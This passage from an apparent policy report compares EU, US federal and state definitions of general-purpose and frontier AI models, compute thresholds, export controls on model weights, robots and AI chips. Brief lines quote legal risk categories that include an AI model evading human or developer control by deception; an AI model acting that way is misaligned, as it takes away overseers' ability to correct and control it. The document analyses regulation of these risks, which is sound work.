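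- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Burden and colleagues suggest scoring a model in each area with a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels. Evaluators label each test question with how much of each ability it requires. They can then see how demanding the questions can become before the model starts to fail, which is more informative than the percentage of questions it gets right. The framework combines the four scores into one measure of generality. Burden and colleagues try it on existing models and recommend where to set thresholds.

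This method addresses several of the problems with using compute as a measure. It would give a chess program a low score however much compute its developer used, and a capable small model a high one. A companion study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), also uses behaviour to decide when a changed model counts as new.

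Benchmark testing also has drawbacks. A small company would have to run the tests or pay someone else to, and it could not know the result before training the model. As with other benchmarks, a regulator would also need to set a pass mark that providers could not easily evade. The Commission has said that it may take benchmarks into account in future and is looking for criteria that smaller companies can apply relatively easily.

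For a robot control model, the framework might be no better than the present test. All four areas concern thinking, not handling objects or moving through a house. A model that only outputs movements could not answer written questions, so an evaluator would need a separate set of physical tasks. The evaluator would again have to decide whether folding towels and folding shirts are one task or two.

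### What providers have to do

The provider of a general-purpose AI model has four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation on the model, including its training and testing, for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules;
- to give companies that build the model into their own systems the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law; and
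- to publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the Union. These duties mostly concern information, which suits a product whose uses are unknown. The provider doesn't have to assess every possible use of the model, but the company that chooses a use should be able to get information about the model.

The developer of the downloadable language model may be exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative if the model counts as free and open-source under the Act. To qualify, the developer must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must also let anyone access, use, change and redistribute the model. A licence that allows only non-commercial use does not qualify, nor does one that requires companies with very many users to make a separate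 agreement. The licence may include reasonable safety restrictions.

The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of the training data, since releasing a model's parameters reveals little about that data. The developer loses the exemption if the model is classified as having systemic risk.

### Models above 10^25 FLOP

The Act adds further duties for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could have a significant impact across the EU market. A model falls in this group if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A language model with 100 billion parameters would pass that threshold after training on nearly 17 trillion tokens, by the same formula as before.

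This threshold is in the Act itself, unlike the 10^23 figure, which the Commission can change by rewriting its guidelines. It applies only to general-purpose AI models, so a pure transcription model would not be in the group even if it were trained with 10^26 FLOP.

A provider must count more kinds of compute towards the 10^25 threshold than towards the 10^23 threshold. For the lower threshold, it includes only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the higher one, it must also include, for example, the compute used to generate private training data. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety testing and failed experiments whose only benefit was what the researchers learned from them.

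The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests designed to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model still isn't among the most advanced. The provider must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safety measures, because the Commission regards these as ways to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

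The fixed threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations fits the definition less well each year. The largest training runs now probably use more than ten times that much compute, so a model just above the threshold may be far from the most advanced. The Commission can adjust the threshold and add other indicators. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* suggests condensing the results of many benchmarks into a few underlying measures of capability, which could help identify the models at the frontier. Another, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes measuring how widely people use a model, because a bias in a very popular model can do widespread damage.

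### Enforcement in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce risks and have models withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

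The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies to have checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they carry systemic risk. Mätzler's firm represents model providers and had found the office very cooperative before the requests.

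*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September, after questions about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents at the two companies, including how many had happened and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission was still gathering information then.

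The procedural rules are also not yet final. Rijo (2026) writes in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that a draft from October would let any of six investigative steps restart the five-year limitation period for fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

The July 2026 amendment did not change the duties of model providers or the 10^25 threshold. Providers can still follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, but the Commission can no longer give such a code general validity through secondary legislation. The amendment also gives the AI Office sole authority over many AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying general-purpose AI model, except for systems related to products under EU safety laws, including machinery. If one company made both the household robot and a general-purpose control model for it, the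 AI Office would supervise the model but not the robot. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines when necessary, but it does not appear to have changed the 10^23 test by early December 2026.

Much of the system still relies on what providers report about themselves. An open letter from three civil-society organisations, which Uuk summarises, urges the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including those about compute. Providers can easily calculate compute, but outsiders who don't know the model's size, the amount of training data or the hardware used can only guess at it.

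## Foundation, frontier and dual-use models in US rules

The EU's test for a general-purpose AI model combines training compute with the kind of output a model can produce. American rules on advanced AI models have relied mainly on a single compute figure, 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The four main American definitions differ in the wording around that figure, some of which concerns how general a model is and some how dangerous it is. The two federal definitions are no longer in force. The other two are in state laws. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

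### The dual-use foundation model

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data so that they or others can adapt it to many uses. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as an AI model that:

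- is "trained on broad data";
- "generally uses self-supervision";
- has tens of billions of parameters or more;
- is "applicable across a wide range of contexts"; and
- performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

Broad training data, self-supervision and applicability across a wide range of contexts are signs of generality. The parameter count measures size, and the last condition concerns danger. The order gave three examples of danger: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model could still meet the definition if it had safeguards against such uses.

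The think tank CNAS (2023) took the term to mean highly capable general-purpose models such as GPT-4. But "contexts" is a looser word than "tasks". A large transcription model serves many industries, so it arguably applies across a wide range of contexts even though it performs only one task. The danger condition excludes it, since turning speech into text is nothing like the order's examples.

A company could not easily tell from this wording whether it had to report, so the order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting both kinds of operation presumably stopped developers from avoiding the rule by switching from one to the other. This interim threshold had no condition about broad data, contexts or danger.

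In practice, the compute threshold determined who had to report, even when it conflicted with the definition of a dual-use foundation model. By the Commission's formula, training a model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That model is large enough for the definition but more than 50 times below the threshold, so its developer had nothing to report even if the model was dangerous. A transcription model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have passed the threshold even though it was not a dual-use foundation model.

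The order required a developer to tell the government about its training plans, its security measures, who held the model's weights (its parameters) and the results of its safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### A lower threshold for biology

The order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences. These models are mostly narrow, but the European Commission uses the same number to help identify general-purpose models.

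A model trained on protein sequences can be dangerous even if it cannot write a letter. Biological design tools such as AlphaFold predict or design biological molecules. According to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, someone could use such tools to design new pathogens or toxins, or to alter a dangerous sequence slightly so that it no longer matches a prohibited one. This ability comes from specialised training, and being able to translate or write code would not add to it.

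The lower threshold therefore implies that a narrow model can be as concerning as a general one trained with a thousand times more compute. This fits awkwardly with the order's own definition, which requires broad training data, use across a wide range of contexts and tens of billions of parameters. A protein model may meet none of these requirements and still cross the threshold. With three billion parameters, it would pass 10^23 operations after about 5.6 trillion training tokens. The drafters evidently wanted reports on such models anyway.

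The type of training data is only a proxy for danger. By BISI's figure, 23% of high-performing biological tools have misuse potential, which suggests that the lower threshold would also have covered many harmless ones. The order did not define "primarily", so a developer who trained a model half on text and half on genomes could have argued for the higher threshold, even if the model was just as capable in biology.

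Besides classifying models, the order directed officials to create a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and similar molecules. Screening applies to a dangerous sequence no matter which model designed it, or whether one did at all. But it would work less well against sequences altered to avoid detection, one of the risks CSET describes, so there is still a reason to monitor the models.

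### The export control on model weights

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule on exports of AI chips and models. The bureau administers US controls on dual-use exports. Its rule created a category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

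The bureau described the category as covering "dual-use" models, but the control applied to any closed model trained with enough compute, regardless of how dangerous or general it was. Although the bureau warned that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons cheaply, it set no lower threshold for biology. Exporting a protein model trained with 10^24 operations would therefore not have required a licence under 4E091.

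The bureau controlled weights because a model is useless without them and anyone who steals them can immediately copy them anywhere. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. Officials would normally have refused licences for most of the world, while the United States' 18 listed partners, including Japan and Germany, had much easier terms. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet because the rule restricted only the transfer of the weights.

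The bureau considered compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance because a model of a given design generally performs better with more of it. It chose 10^26 partly because it thought it was too late to control weaker models. Companies already stored them around the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones. The bureau still considered some of those models' capabilities "concerning", so the threshold reflected what the government could still control at least as much as what it considered dangerous.

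Published models were exempt. The bureau knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. A developer could therefore publish its weights to the whole world without a licence, even though it might need one to send the same weights to a single company in Brazil. The bureau was presumably relying on developers' commercial reasons for keeping their best models closed.

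A second exemption raised the threshold as published models improved. It covered any closed model trained with fewer operations than developers would need to match the best published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 4 × 10^26 operations, the control would start there instead of at 10^26. This is the rule's most sensible feature, since there is little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. It would also have kept old models from accumulating in the controlled category.

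However, the exemption depended on a comparison of training operations and did not depend on the closed model's own scores. A closed transcription model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would still have needed a licence in this example, although it would do very badly on general benchmarks. The bureau's explanation refers to "less powerful" models, so its officials might have been lenient if the exporter had asked for a classification.

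The control had almost no practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the whole rule. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) as defunct.

### California and New York

California's law on frontier AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), separates generality from scale more clearly than either federal rule. It first defines a foundation model as an AI model that is:

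- "trained on a broad data set";
- "designed for generality of output"; and
- "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including the developer's later training. The duties concern "catastrophic risk", but danger is not part of either definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a specified way, to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The specified ways include giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control.

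The law does not explain "generality of output". Read literally, the phrase could cover a transcription model, which can produce almost any sentence because people can say almost anything. The more natural reading excludes the model because its developer designed it for one job. The model would probably also fail the last condition, unless "adaptable" includes heavy retraining for another task. "Distinctive" presumably means "distinct".

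In its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls frontier models "highly generalizable" and expects them to help science, medicine and the economy. It attributes their catastrophic risks to "their immense capabilities". The law likewise uses generality to describe the kind of model and compute as a proxy for its capability.

Whether a model counts as a frontier model also depends almost entirely on compute. Without the 10^26 threshold, the definition would cover almost every language model, including small ones from universities. Removing the three conditions on generality would add hardly any models, because few companies would use that much compute on a model with a single task.

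The law's whistleblower protections are an exception because they cover safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk from a *foundation* model of any size. They therefore protect an employee who warns about a small language model, but may not protect one who warns about a protein model if that model is too narrow to be a foundation model. That employee might have to use California's general whistleblower law instead.

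A developer's duties depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The report must state the model's intended uses, but those uses don't limit the developer's duties as they often would in product-safety law. Developers whose annual revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and only they face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train an equally powerful model and have far fewer obligations.

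California's legislators recognised that their threshold might miss some risky models, writing that foundation models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Compute is a simple test that developers can apply before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify.

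New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, did not at first require a model to be general-purpose. It covered "an artificial intelligence model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The compute also had to cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A model built only for transcription could therefore have qualified if its training exceeded both thresholds.

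The governor had negotiated changes with legislators and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the earlier definition with California's three conditions and its 10^26 threshold. It also added the $500 million revenue test, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says narrows the group of large developers with extra duties. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's legal code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

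The two states' laws now differ more in the duties they impose than in the models they cover. For instance, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days.

### A classified test of hacking ability

Congress has not enacted a replacement for the federal definitions. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service identified only proposals, including a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before release. The closest thing to a federal replacement is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

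The order creates the category of "covered frontier model" without defining it. Officials must develop classified benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. The order sets no conditions on compute, training data or range of tasks, so a specialised program that could only break into computers might qualify. A general model that was poor at hacking would not, even if it were more capable overall.

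Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order bars using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service warns that the system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government has not relied on voluntary cooperation alone.

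CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. It was still secret in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is unknown which models the framework covers. A Japanese trade report, クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), says the review excludes open-weight models and calls that a strange place to draw the line.

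The criticism seems fair. The export rule could exempt published weights because anyone can download them without stealing them. That reason doesn't apply to a review before release, when the weights are still secret. If anything, a government would have more reason to test a model whose developer is about to publish the weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

A direct test of hacking ability, unlike a count of training operations, doesn't become less accurate as training grows more efficient. Keeping the benchmarks secret may also make it harder for developers to train models to do badly on them. But a company cannot work out for itself whether its model qualifies, and outsiders cannot check the result. California's reviewers have to take federal thresholds into account, but they would struggle to copy a classified one.

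### Three models under each rule

The table shows how these rules apply to three models. The first is a downloadable language model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, which users could easily modify to help with cyberattacks. The second is a closed transcription model trained with the same amount of compute, at a cost of more than $100 million. The third is a closed protein model trained with 10^24 operations. The results assume that no published model was good enough to raise the export threshold.

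| Rule | What it tests | Language model | Transcription model | Protein model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, definition | Generality, size and danger | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Order 14110, interim threshold | Compute and type of data | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Export control 4E091 | Compute and closed weights | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Compute and cost | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
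| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Generality and compute | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Order 14409 | Hacking ability | Reportedly outside the review | Not covered | Not covered |

The generality conditions matter mainly for the transcription model. They exempt its developer from publishing reports about catastrophic risks that the model can hardly pose. This is a reasonable use of a generality test, although a transcription model that large is unlikely to exist.

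The same conditions could do harm in the case of the protein model. Only the interim threshold in Order 14110 covers it, and that threshold doesn't require a model to be general. If California lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 10^23 operations, it would bring in many ordinary language models but still miss the protein model, because a frontier model must first be a foundation model. To cover dangerous biological models, legislators would have to name them separately, as the White House did in 2023.

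## Specially designed and general-purpose goods in export controls

California and New York add duties for the developers of very large general-purpose models, but in export law a general-purpose design more often reduces the manufacturer's obligations. A company usually needs a licence to export a motor it developed for a military vehicle, but often does not need one for a similar motor developed for general use.

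### Control lists, end uses and catch-all controls

A control list describes the goods, software and technology that need a licence for export to particular countries. Groups of governments agree on much of its content. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states, maintains lists of conventional arms and dual-use items. Similar groups cover missiles, nuclear equipment, and chemical and biological weapons. The EU's dual-use list implements these agreements, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2016)616* (2021).

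The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the main American list of dual-use items, the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, such as 2B007 for certain robots. BIS revised that entry, among others, to match decisions the Wassenaar members made in 2017. Ordinary goods that fit no entry are labelled EAR99 and rarely need a licence. Goods subject only to anti-terrorism controls are the next least restricted.

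An end-use control depends on what the customer will do with an item, or on who the customer is. The US regulations put list-based controls in one part and end-use controls in another, but both can apply to the same product. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which relaxed the policy on selling some AI chips to China, had to amend both parts.

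A catch-all control is an end-use control that covers items that are not on any control list. For instance, an exporter may need a licence for an ordinary pump if it knows the buyer will use the pump to make nerve gas. End-use controls can also cover products that fall just outside a list entry. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay below the performance limits for AI chips, but the US government told the company that exporting it violated restrictions on supercomputer end uses, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*.

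"Catch-all" has another meaning in the American regulations, where it describes a kind of paragraph within the list. Paragraph 9A610.x, for example, covers any part "specially designed" for a military aircraft without naming types of parts. An exporter of aircraft parts therefore has to know what "specially designed" means.

### What "specially designed" covers

The meaning of "specially designed" used to be uncertain. In 1975 the US delegation to COCOM, the Cold War body that coordinated Western export controls, explained the term as equipment "used solely for a particular purpose". Under that reading, a single civilian use could exempt an item from control. The public comment *EAR Specially Designed Definition* quotes this explanation and criticises a later court decision, in the Lachman case, for rejecting it in favour of a much broader meaning.

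The government published the current definition in the Federal Register (2013), and it took effect that October. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) describes it as "catch-and-release", meaning that it first catches a broad group of items and then releases some.

The definition catches an item that meets either of two conditions:

- as a result of its development, the item has properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions in a list entry; or
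- the item is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software "for use in or with" a product on the Commerce Control List or the separate munitions list.

BIS illustrates the first condition with a garage door opener. List entry 1A007 covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that somebody could use to trigger a bomb. But the opener has a short range and fairly simple coding, so it lacks the properties that detonation equipment needs. A device with a longer range, more advanced coding and signals specific to blasting caps would be specially designed.

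The condition for parts and software is much broader because the item needs no special property. A plain hose for use in a military aircraft meets it. BIS narrows the condition with six releases, which apply only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software.

The releases do not apply to finished products, so the manufacturer of a complete robot cannot free it from control by proving that it was developed for general use. The manufacturer has to show that the robot lacks the properties in the list entry.

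### The six releases

A part or piece of software is not specially designed if it meets any one of these conditions:

1. An official decision has already placed it in a category that does not depend on special design.
2. It is a fastener, washer, spring, wire or one of a few other minor parts that the definition names.
3. It has the same function and performance, and the same or "equivalent" form and fit, as a part used in a product that is already in production and is either unlisted or subject only to anti-terrorism controls.
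4. Its developer knew that it would go into both a listed product and a product that is unlisted or subject only to anti-terrorism controls.
5. Its developer made it as a "general purpose commodity or software", with no knowledge that it was for a particular product or type of product.
6. Its developer knew that it would go into unlisted products, either alone or together with products subject only to anti-terrorism controls.

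An exporter that thinks a release applies to a part can check the release without first working out whether the definition catches the part. It can also apply for an official decision that the part does not warrant control as specially designed, but the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State must all agree.

The general-purpose release excludes items developed for a type of product, as well as those developed for a particular product. The regulation gives the F/A-18 fighter as an example of a particular product, and "an aircraft or machine tool" as examples of a type. A hinge developed for aircraft in general would therefore not qualify, even if it fitted every aircraft.

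BIS nevertheless writes that the release covers a part developed for "machine tools, medical equipment and aircraft". This is slightly puzzling, because the developer evidently knows of three types of product. BIS seems to mean that the developer did not design the part around any one of them.

### A robot joint as an example

Suppose an American company makes a motorised robot joint with a motor, gearbox, position sensor and circuit board in one housing. A foreign customer wants to build it into the arm of an uncrewed army vehicle. Assume the vehicle falls under entry 0A606, which covers certain military vehicles and has its own catch-all paragraph for specially designed parts.

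The joint is a component for use in a listed product, so the definition catches it even though the joint has no military features. The company now has to look for a release.

No official decision covers the joint, and a joint is not one of the minor parts in the definition. But suppose a company already mass-produces an unlisted warehouse robot with the same joint. The production release then excludes the joint from the definition, even if its developer originally made it for the army. A prototype of the warehouse robot would not be enough, since the robot must be in production.

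The military version may differ slightly from the warehouse version. BIS explains "equivalent" with the example of an aircraft fuel pump. A civilian pump reshaped only to fit into a military aircraft is equivalent to the original, but a pump that is also made of stronger materials so that it can pump at higher pressure is not. By the same reasoning, the joint's maker could move the mounting holes and keep the release, but would lose it by strengthening the gears to lift heavier loads.

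The remaining releases depend on what the developer knew while designing the joint. The table shows how the same joint's status could vary with its history. Every row except the second assumes that no ordinary robot in production uses an equivalent joint.

| History of the joint | Specially designed? |
|---|---|
| Developed only for the army vehicle | Yes |
| Developed only for the army vehicle, but now also in a mass-produced warehouse robot | No, because of the production release |
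| Developed from the start for both the vehicle and warehouse robots | No, because the developer had both uses in mind |
| Developed for robots, medical scanners and camera mounts, with no particular product in mind | No, because of the general-purpose release |
| Developed only for unlisted household robots, before the vehicle's maker discovered it | No, because the developer had only unlisted products in mind |
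| Developed for general use, but the company kept no records | Yes |

A joint developed for "robots" and nothing else is harder to classify. If an aircraft is a type of product, a robot presumably is too, so the general-purpose release may not apply even though robots do thousands of jobs. The company would be safer relying on the release for parts used in both listed and unlisted products, provided it knew about both uses when it designed the joint.

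Knowledge of a military customer can therefore defeat a claim under one release that the joint was for general use. Under another release, however, the company must prove that knowledge as part of showing that it had both military and civilian products in mind.

### What the design records must prove

The company can use a release that depends on its knowledge only if it has documents from the time of development. BIS lists concept designs, marketing plans, declarations in patent applications and contracts as examples. The documents "in their totality" must establish every element of the release.

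A good file supporting the general-purpose release might include a specification that sets torque and weight targets without naming a robot, and a marketing plan aimed at several industries. An email describing the army as the likely first buyer would weaken the file. The American arms regulations contain the same release and the same record-keeping requirement, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Under those rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to LegalFix's *Section 120.41*, so a developer cannot protect itself just by avoiding certainty.

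Sales figures matter much less, because BIS treats a part's first use and main market as irrelevant to these releases. If the records show that the developer designed the joint for general use, the joint keeps its status even if the army buys 95% of the output.

A company that buys joints from a supplier may know nothing about their development. It can still use the production release, which does not depend on that history, and it can reconsider the other releases if it later obtains the original documents.

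This system favours companies that record their plans carefully. A start-up that designed a general-purpose joint on a whiteboard may need a licence that a larger competitor with a full archive does not. But officials have almost no other way to verify what an engineer intended ten years ago, and documents from that time are harder to invent than a later explanation.

The joint may still be subject to other controls after a release. The company has to check whether another list entry covers it because of its performance, and whether the customer or end use requires a licence. Separate rules cover controlled parts inside larger foreign products.

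### The definition of a robot

The Wassenaar and US lists share a definition of "robot" that includes generality as one of its elements. Under the BIS version, a robot is a manipulation mechanism that:

- is "multifunctional";
- can position or orient material, parts, tools or special devices through variable movements in three dimensions;
- has at least three servo-devices, which are motors or similar drives under automatic control; and
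- has "user-accessible programmability", either by recording and replaying movements or by means of a computer.

The last condition is that the user can change the program without mechanical intervention. The definition therefore excludes older machines whose pins, cams or fixed stops limit their movements. It also excludes certain automated warehouse cranes, and mechanisms that a person can only operate by hand or remotely. A two-armed machine that depends entirely on a remote operator isn't a robot for export purposes, even if it can do many different chores.

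The regulation does not define "multifunctional". A bare factory arm should qualify, because it can do different tasks with different tools. An arm fitted for welding should also qualify if its owner can change the tool, although this is less certain if its controller is permanently configured for welding. It is again unclear whether the pallet-moving humanoid qualifies, because its body is versatile but its software is narrow.

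The household robot may fall outside this definition for a different reason, even though it is the most versatile machine among the examples. If the manufacturer locks the software, the owner may only be able to tell the robot which chore to do, and it is debatable whether an instruction such as "Fold the towels" counts as programming. The drafters evidently had in mind factory machines, which do nothing until an engineer programs them.

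### Robots for explosives, radiation and high altitudes

Most robots that meet the definition are still free of the stricter controls. Entry 2B007, in the eCFR's text of August 2026, covers only robots with at least one of these features:

- special design to meet national safety standards for potentially explosive munitions environments;
- special design or a rating to withstand a total radiation dose above 5,000 gray without losing performance; or
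- special design to operate above 30,000 metres.

A related entry, 2B207, covers robots and end effectors specially designed to meet safety standards for handling high explosives, according to *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of the list. 2B007 and 2B207 both concern places where few civilian robots work. Civilian robots do work in paint-spraying booths, where solvent vapour can explode, so 2B007 expressly excludes robots specially designed for those booths.

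The radiation condition also covers a robot "rated" for the dose, whatever its designer intended. A general-purpose factory arm would fall under the entry if its manufacturer later certified that it could survive 6,000 gray. The explosives condition does require special design, so an ordinary robot arm does not qualify merely because a weapons factory buys it.

The entry also includes specially designed controllers and end effectors but does not mention joints. A gripper developed only for a munitions robot is therefore on the list, while a joint developed for the same robot is on it only if another entry covers it.

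Robots that can use sensor readings in real time to create or change their own programs fall under 2B997, which has only anti-terrorism controls. The wording seems to fit modern robot control models quite well. The list therefore controls robots for adaptability, but much less strictly than for radiation hardening.

The table applies these entries to the seven test machines, before any end-use control.

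| Machine | Robot under the definition? | Likely entry |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm without a tool | Yes | 2B997 if it uses sensors to change its program |
| Arm fitted for welding | Probably | The same, or 2B999, which lists some welding machines |
| Robot vacuum | No, because it doesn't manipulate objects | No robot entry |
| Two-armed household robot | Depends on whether its owner can program it | 2B997 if it is a robot |
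| Pallet-moving humanoid | Depends on the meaning of "multifunctional" | 2B997 if it is a robot and uses sensors to change its program |
| Transcription model | No | No robot entry |
| Downloadable language model | No | No robot entry |

Fitting a specific tool, such as a welder, can bring an otherwise general arm under an additional control. Entry 2B999 includes laser welders and MIG welders, a common type of electric welder, and exporting these to Pakistan or North Korea requires a licence.

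### Chips for data centres

The American rules on AI chips combine a performance test with a test of purpose. Entry 3A090 measures performance with two figures. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Performance density is that figure divided by the relevant area of the chip in square millimetres. Using density makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting one large processor into several small ones.

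The table shows how the entry worked in the eCFR's text of August 2026.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Designed or marketed for data centres | Neither designed nor marketed for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Covered | Covered, but two licence exceptions may apply |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Covered | Not covered |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Covered | Not covered |
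| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Covered | Not covered |

A graphics chip that performs 350 trillion eight-bit operations per second on an area of 700 square millimetres has a total processing performance of 2,800 (350 × 8) and a performance density of 4 (2,800 ÷ 700). The entry does not cover this chip if its maker designed it for video games and markets it only to gamers, but it does if the maker also advertises it for servers. A chip of this kind in a household robot would normally fall outside the entry too.

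This test is stricter than one based only on the designer's purpose, because either design or marketing is enough. But manufacturers can still influence the result through their sales material. A buyer who puts thousands of gaming chips into a data centre may get much of the same computing power. The limit of 4,800 reduces this problem because the entry covers any chip above it, regardless of its maker's purpose.

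Whether the entry covers a chip does not depend on how many kinds of program the chip can run. The entry includes versatile graphics processors as well as application-specific chips, which may do little except run AI models. Use in a data centre is weak evidence of whether a chip is general-purpose.

A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs often cannot know where the chips will end up. The rule therefore presumes that the advanced logic chips it exports are covered and meant for data centres. Under the August text, the factory could rebut this presumption with a statement from an approved or authorised designer that the chip was below the performance limits, or by showing, under certain packaging conditions, that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A customer's assurance was not enough. When the manufacturer cannot reliably find out a chip's purpose, the rule uses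 its physical features instead.

A rule that took effect on 19 November narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on, but excluded qualifying American-owned customers.

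The November rule also added an end-use control, which requires a licence for advanced computing items in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) explained that the aim was to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. The customer's headquarters already mattered for direct sales. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that a Chinese-owned company needs a licensed supplier even if its office is in another country.

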